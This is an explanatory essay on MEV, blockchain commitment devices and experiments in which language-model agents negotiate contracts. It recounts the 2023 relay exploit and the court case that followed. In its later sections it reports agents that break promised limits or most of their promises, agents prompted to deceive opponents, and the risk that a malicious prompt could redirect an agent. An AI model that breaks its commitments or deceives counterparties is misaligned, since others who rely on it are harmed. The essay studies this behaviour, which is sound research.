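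The argument does not hold for every fast game. A slow device can govern fast moves if the players commit beforehand and the device punishes violations afterwards. In the Stop Light Game, the cars could make their deposits a day early and cross in seconds, and the contract could destroy a cheater's deposit an hour later. This works when the players foresee the game, the moves leave evidence the contract can use, and the deposit exceeds what a player could gain by cheating.

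Block production often fails to meet these conditions. Nobody knows in advance which trades will arrive, and a producer that delays a message can blame the network. The waiting time may also be longer than one block. Sun's model treats a block as final once the network publishes it, which is true only of some blockchains, according to the slides. Faster blocks would leave less time for manipulation, but 12 seconds, or even one, is a very long time for a trading program.

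Sun equates MEV with the problem of aligning AI, arguing that both involve capable agents acting beyond the reach of commitments. The comparison works better for conflicts between agents with different owners. A trading bot that exploits a user is usually doing what its owner wants, so it offers little evidence about AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend.

### The April 2023 exploit

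The $20 million loss that Sun and colleagues cite happened inside a system designed to manage MEV. Most Ethereum validators use MEV-Boost, open-source software from Flashbots, to sell the right to assemble their blocks to specialized builders, who combine profitable bundles of trades and compete to offer the most valuable block. Because a validator who saw a block in advance could copy its trades, a trusted intermediary called a relay shows the validator only a summary. Once the validator signs the summary, which commits it to the block, the relay releases the contents.

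Flashbots' *Post mortem* (2023) describes how one validator got around this commitment. It sent out bait trades that would accept any price, and several sandwich bots tried to exploit them. The validator then signed an invalid summary. A relay called ultra sound released the block's contents without checking the summary, and the network rejected the invalid block. The validator was then free to publish its own block, which used the bots' trades against them. Chowdhary's *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (2026) reports that prosecutors cited a bot that paid $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25.

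Ethereum can penalize a validator for signing two conflicting blocks. But the standard deposit was then 32 ether, worth less than $60,000, so even losing all of it would not have deterred a theft of $20 million. Sun and colleagues warn about this problem with rare, enormous gains.

Relays fixed the flaw by withholding a block's contents until they had successfully published the block. While investigating, the relay operators found a related attack, in which a validator asks for the contents too late to publish the block and uses them in its next one. They stopped answering requests after two seconds, then extended the limit to three because honest validators were missing their turns. Flashbots could not tell a slow validator from a malicious one. In *Note on increased number of forked blocks/missed slots* (2023), Flashbots added that the first fix had slowed the relays while the network was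 producing more competing blocks.

### The criminal case

In May 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice announced wire fraud and conspiracy charges against Anton and James Peraire-Bueno (*Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency*). The Flashbots post-mortem describes the same event, though it predates the charges and does not name the attacker. Blockworks' *DOJ charges 2 brothers tied to $25M attack on MEV bots* (2024) connects the indictment to the April 2023 attack and the flaw in MEV-Boost, and Chowdhary reports that the court's opinion describes the same failure at the same relay. Flashbots first estimated the loss at about $20 million, and prosecutors later put it at about $25 million.

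Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025 because the jury could not agree on a verdict after a three-week trial and three days of deliberation (Bloomberg Law, *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict*, 2025). On 16 November 2026 she acquitted both brothers of all charges. Her main reason, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, was that prosecutors had not shown that the brothers made a material misrepresentation, which wire fraud requires. The summary the brothers signed contained false data, but the relay never checked it, so the data did not affect what the relay did.

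Clarke also noted that the trades did not take place on a regulated market with rules against such conduct. She described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use", according to Toon's *Code is Law* (2026). She accepted that the scheme may have gone against the spirit of MEV-Boost's design, but did not consider that fraud. Toon adds that Clarke compared the case to the 2022 exploit of Mango Markets, a crypto trading platform, where similar reasoning led to the charges being overturned.

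The acquittal doesn't make such exploits legal. Clarke said that the question was not whether the conduct was "right or moral, or even whether it violated uncharged crimes". Her decision does not bind other courts, and because it concerned criminal fraud, it doesn't settle whether victims could sue. But it suggests that an agent should not count on fraud law to protect it when a block producer breaks an unwritten rule. Explicit terms might help, since a validator's false promise to a relay that relied on it would be closer to ordinary fraud. Enforcing those terms would require an identifiable validator and a court with authority over it, which decentralized devices were supposed to make unnecessary.

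### What protocol changes can fix

MEV-Boost was designed to give small validators the same access to MEV as large ones, so that the profits do not concentrate block production in a few hands. It was not designed to stop sandwich attacks, and users can lose just as much with it, since the builder still sees their trades and chooses the order. Building the sale of blocks into Ethereum's own protocol would go further and remove the need to trust a relay. Flashbots asked researchers to study the April 2023 flaws with such designs in mind, because variants of those flaws might reappear in them.

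Inclusion lists deal with transactions that a block producer leaves out. Other validators list the pending transactions they have seen, and the network rejects a block that omits them without a valid reason, such as a lack of space. This would help the honest bidder whose opening message a producer wanted to delay, but not the user in the sandwich example, because the trader wants the user's sale in the block.

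Encryption addresses sandwiches more directly. If users encrypt their transactions until the order is fixed, traders cannot see a trade's direction or the minimum the user has set. But if a committee holds the decryption key, its members can collude to read the transactions early. If senders decrypt their own transactions, they can wait to see how prices move and then refuse, so the system needs deposits like those in the two-round auction. Encryption that anyone can open after a certain time avoids both problems, but Chitra and colleagues note that it has seen little practical use because it depends on stronger cryptographic assumptions. No form of encryption stops traders from profiting from the price changes a transaction causes after it takes effect.

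Secrecy also suits some commitments better than others. A bid or a trade can stay hidden until the order of transactions is fixed, but a promise to cooperate if the other player does has no effect unless that player knows about it before moving. The agent therefore has to reveal the promise early, and anyone else who sees it can act on it too.

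## Whether AI agents cooperate when they can commit, and who gets the gain

### The advantage of committing first

In Sun's model, the operator of a commitment device can take everything the players gain by cooperating. A player who commits before the others can sometimes do the same. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, treat a smart contract as a way for a player to remove some of its own future moves from the game tree before everyone plays the remaining game. They prove that giving one player a contract is equivalent to making it the Stackelberg leader, the player who commits first and to whom the others respond. Having the first contract is never a disadvantage, because the player can always publish one that commits it to nothing.

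One agent's ability to commit can seriously disadvantage everyone else. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) gives an example in which player 2 has a coin worth 1 and can keep it or give it to player 1. Player 1 then decides whether to start a nuclear war that destroys both. Without a contract, player 2 keeps the coin, because player 1 would never carry out a threat to start the war. But if player 1 first publishes a contract that starts the war unless player 1 receives the coin, player 2 hands it over, and the contract has moved the coin without creating any value.

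If both players have contracts, the leader can also respond to the contract the follower chooses. Landis and Schwartzbach use this to attack an escrow contract designed for online sales. Suppose an item is worth 10 to the buyer and costs 5, so the buyer gains 5 from an honest sale. Each side puts down a deposit of 2. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the contract checks the item against a digital fingerprint that the seller published earlier. If the item matches, the buyer loses the deposit.

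Suppose the seller commits to sending the wrong item unless the buyer commits to disputing the right one. A buyer who refuses gets a refund and gains nothing. A buyer who complies gets the item and loses the deposit but still gains 3, so the buyer complies. The seller earns the same as in an honest sale, so the proof works only if an indifferent player prefers to hurt the other. This attack is therefore less worrying than the coin example, where the threat is profitable.

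Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if the ability to commit leaves its equilibrium outcomes unchanged, whatever order the players commit in. The escrow contract above is not resilient, but another escrow contract is, because it sends disputes to a fallible outside arbiter. A false dispute could then cost the seller money, so the seller no longer has a reason to demand one. Designers can check for resilience efficiently in two-player games where both players see every move, but the problem is computationally intractable in general.

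Committing first can benefit other players too. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes a contract that gets one user's transaction into the next block at almost no cost and forces the other users into a lottery for the remaining space. All the users benefit because they stop bidding against each other, while the block producers lose the fees. According to *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024), a block producer that commits first could in theory take a user's entire gain from a trade, but Landis and Schwartzbach do not think the attack is feasible on today's blockchains.

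### Contracts between trained agents

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning studied contracts before language models could negotiate them. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposes a contract that moves reward between agents depending on what they do. The contract takes effect only if all the other agents accept it. The paper proves that if the agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts and observe the whole game, every equilibrium produces the highest possible total reward.

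This result is stronger than that of Kalai and colleagues, whose devices left mutual defection as one of many equilibria. The results differ because here a single agent proposes the contract and keeps the gain from it, which gives that agent an incentive to propose the contract with the largest gain.

In one Prisoner's Dilemma, players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. Agent A could propose that B pay it 0.9 if both cooperate, and that anyone who defects alone pay the other 2. Under this contract, both agents do best by cooperating, and A ends up with 2.9 and B with 1.1. B accepts because it would get only 1 without the contract. By raising the payment towards 1, A could bring B's gain as close to zero as it liked.

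Sun and colleagues emphasize this outcome and describe it as something an agent learns to do. Christoffersen and colleagues also derive it from the theory, where it depends on B being unable to make a counteroffer. If real agents can bargain, the proposer's share should be smaller. But Sun and colleagues expect deployed agents to compete to be the leader, and not only by making offers faster. For example, an agent could flood the network with messages so that the mediator never receives its rivals' commitments.

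The journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen, Damani and colleagues, 2024), tests contracts in one-move games and in simulations of traffic, pollution and shared resources. The agents in these tests must be trained on each game, whereas language models can play from a written description, which makes them much easier to test in new games.

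### GPT-4 and penalties for defecting

One of the first such tests was *Get It Cooperating* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), in which language models played three games with and without contracts. Xinyuan Sun, the lead author of the 2023 paper, took part in the work, and Flashbots sponsored it. The main results come from GPT-4 agents, with ten runs for each of the simpler games and five for each version of Harvest.

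| Game | Total reward without contracts | Total reward with contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 20 | 60 |
| Public goods | 60 | 84 |
| Harvest | 10.32 | 13.72 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two shops choose a high or low price for coconuts. An agent can propose a contract that requires any shop charging the high price to pay the other a penalty, and the agent chooses the amount. With contracts, the agents reached mutual cooperation after one round on average.

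The size of the improvement is doubtful, however. In the paper's sample prompt, two cooperating shops earn $20 each, and no outcome gives them more than $40 in total. The reported total of 60 is impossible with those payoffs, so either the runs used different payoffs or the figure is wrong. In the sample answer, GPT-4 correctly works out that a $15 penalty is enough to deter defection, but then mistakenly decides to charge the low price even if the other shop rejects the contract. Without a contract, the high price always earns more. Some of the cooperation in these games may therefore come from GPT-4's general tendency to cooperate.

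In the public goods game, five players each have 100 tokens and decide how many to invest. The game multiplies the total invested by 1.2 and divides it equally among them. A player who holds back one token saves 1 and loses only 0.24 in returns, so a penalty above 0.76 for each token held back makes full investment the best choice. If everyone invests everything, the group gains 100 tokens in total. The agents achieved this in 80% of runs with contracts. In one of the remaining runs, an agent refused the contract and invested nothing, and the other agents began to copy it.

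Harvest is harder because it runs for 20 rounds. Four agents collect apples, which grow back faster when other apples are nearby. The contract penalizes agents that pick apples where few are left. With contracts, the apples lasted 18 rounds on average instead of 13.

Yan and colleagues also gave contracts to only two of the four agents. Those two collected 1.43 more per game than the others, which the paper describes as a 28.6% advantage. The percentage roughly fits the reported totals if 1.43 is the difference between the two pairs' totals. If so, the agents without contracts earned about 2.6 each, the same as when nobody had contracts, and the agents with contracts received the entire gain.

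When all four agents had contracts, though, the experiment was unlikely to reveal an unfair split. The contracts apply the same penalty to everyone, so the proposer cannot demand payment for cooperating the way agent A did above. The equal rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma result from the contracts' design and do not show that GPT-4 would have been generous.

Yan and colleagues then let the Harvest agents choose whom to contract with and for how long. The agents played worse the more terms they had to consider, although the researchers had expected this freedom to help. GPT-4 also sometimes agreed to limits on picking nearby apples, then broke them and incurred the penalty. According to Flashbots' *FRP-38*, a summary of the project, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 rarely did this because they rejected more contracts.

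### Contracts that agents negotiate themselves

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduced CT-Bench, a larger and more recent test that gives agents much more to negotiate over. Two players cross a four-by-four board of coloured squares, and a player must give up a chip of a square's colour to enter it. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, and each also gets two green chips. Reaching the goal is worth 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and a player who doesn't reach it gets nothing. Each player is a model prompted to be selfish.

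Players can promise to pay for each other's later moves, but they can also break those promises. This creates the problem that commitment devices are supposed to solve, because one player may need to help first and hope that the other returns the favour. Before the game starts, the players can negotiate one of three kinds of contract:

- A coded trading contract lists the squares each player will pay for. The game makes these payments automatically, and a player who has run out of the promised chips scores zero.
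- A natural-language trading contract covers the same kind of deal but consists of the negotiation itself. Another language model reads it before each move and decides whether the contract applies.
- A points contract makes a player hand over some of its points if it reaches the goal.

Wyse and colleagues tested six models on 80 boards, with each model playing against a copy of itself. Coded trading contracts raised the average joint reward from 0.77 to 0.89 of the maximum. Points contracts barely changed it (0.78), and natural-language contracts lowered it slightly (0.75).

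Contracts helped most where models had cooperated least without them. GPT-4.1 improved from 0.72 to 0.88, Qwen-3-235B from 0.66 to 0.90 and Qwen-3-30B from 0.52 to 0.82. The other three models, which had scored higher than these without contracts, changed by no more than 0.02.

On the boards where each player needed the other's chips, both players finished in 79% of games with coded contracts, 61% with no contract and 46% with natural-language contracts. The negotiated contracts usually covered too few squares, so the players still had to trade during the game. With a natural-language contract they proposed fewer than half as many trades as with a coded one, and when they refused to trade, they usually cited the contract as the reason. An incomplete contract can therefore be worse than none if the agents treat it as complete. Poor enforcement does not explain the 46% figure, since the judge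 made only three mistakes in the 1,155 moves it approved.

The clearest evidence that enforcement matters comes from games between different models. When Qwen-3-30B moved first against GPT-4.1 without a contract, it broke 96 of its 102 promises and scored 51.5 on average, while GPT-4.1 scored 3.2. With coded contracts, Qwen-3-30B's score rose to 65.2 and GPT-4.1's to 48.5. The contracts protected GPT-4.1, which kept its promises, and also left Qwen-3-30B better off.

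Contracts also helped less in a version of the game where players exchange chips immediately, so there is no promise to break. In that version, coded contracts raised the joint reward only from 0.81 to 0.84.

### Who gained on unequal boards

On half of the boards, one player could reach the goal alone and the other could not. With coded trading contracts, the weaker player's average reward rose by 68%, and the stronger player's did not change significantly. The theory of Stackelberg leaders suggests that the stronger player, who also made the first proposal, should have taken most of the gain instead. Both players did better than they could have alone in only 6% of games with contracts, and in none without them.

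Wyse and colleagues suggest that the stronger player failed to see how to use its advantage. To profit from a trading contract, it had to work out which new route the contract would open, then get the other player to pay for squares along it. The models often settled for an even exchange instead. If Wyse and colleagues are right, more capable models may bargain harder, and the weaker player's gain could shrink.

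Points contracts give some support to this view, because demanding points takes no route planning. On 39% of the unequal boards, only one player received any points from the other. Even when neither player had an advantage, the one who made the first proposal got about 60% of the points. That is much less than the nearly complete share in the theory, but the players could make counteroffers for up to eight turns. Smart contracts mostly move money, so points contracts are probably the better guide to how agents would divide the gain on a blockchain.

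Transparency also made the division more unequal. In a separate test with GPT-4.1, the stronger player negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points when the players could see each other's positions and chips, and 5.1 when they could not. To cooperate, agents need to see each other's commitments, but an agent that can also see how badly the other side needs a deal can demand more in return.

These results are limited because five of the six models played each board only once with each type of contract. GPT-4.1 played each board five times. The ranking of the contracts stayed the same, but its success rate with natural-language contracts changed by 10 percentage points. The models also date from 2025, and stronger ones may negotiate differently.

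### Programs written by language models

Language models can also write the kind of program that Tennenholtz imagined, which reads the other player's program before choosing a move. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, began by testing whether models understand such programs. They showed the models 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. An agent that relied on these predictions would misjudge about one program in eight, which could harm the agent if its opponents deliberately wrote misleading code.

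The researchers then had agents based on the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. Each program played ten rounds, after which the agents could see what had happened, read the opponent's code and write a new program. The agents went through this cycle ten times. The researchers told some agents only to maximize their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents took some advantage of the cooperative ones but did not do much better than their opponents overall.

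To see which type would survive in the long run, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which types with above-average scores become more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of only cooperative agents and one of only deceptive agents were both stable. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take each other's coins, the agents that simply maximized their score replaced both other types. The agents' ability to read each other's code therefore did not guarantee cooperation.

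It is also unclear how much the code reading contributed. The programs inspected their opponents' code much more in the first of the ten games than in later ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved towards simple strategies that copy the opponent's last move, which work because the game is repeated. Tennenholtz's result matters most when players meet only once and have no history to rely on. The experiment shows that models can write and understand conditional strategies, but it is only weak evidence that they cooperate because of a commitment.

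### The test the 2023 paper asked for

In all of these studies, the researchers supplied the enforcement. The contracts between trained agents were part of the simulated game. Yan and colleagues used software to transfer the rewards, and in the coconut game, the researchers stated in the prompt that a local court would enforce the contract perfectly. In CT-Bench, the game's code made the payments, with a language model as judge where needed. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran the submitted programs themselves and gave each one its opponent's true source code.

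These studies test whether agents can use a commitment device that works perfectly. None of them put agents on a real blockchain or had them face a block producer with its own interests. Sun and colleagues asked whether agents can use a working device, and also how much worse they do when the device is imperfect and somebody profits from exploiting it. The studies provide a fair amount of evidence on the first question and none on the second. The next steps listed in Flashbots' project summary were to let agents write their own contracts, combine contracts in sequence and train models on game data, but they did not include an adversarial operator.

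Researchers could start without a live blockchain by adding a third agent to CT-Bench that sees both players' proposed contracts, decides which one takes effect first and accepts payments for doing so. If Sun's model is right, the players would give up much of the improvement from 0.77 to 0.89 in bids to this agent. But the agent might fail to exploit its position, as the stronger players failed to on the unequal boards.

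Such an operator could also manipulate language-model agents through text. Yan and colleagues warn that a malicious prompt could change an agent's behaviour, and recommend limiting the contracts agents can sign and checking those contracts formally. Their own results and those from CT-Bench also support using simple contracts with precise terms. However, agents that can sign only a few standard contracts will miss some of the cooperative outcomes that are possible in theory.
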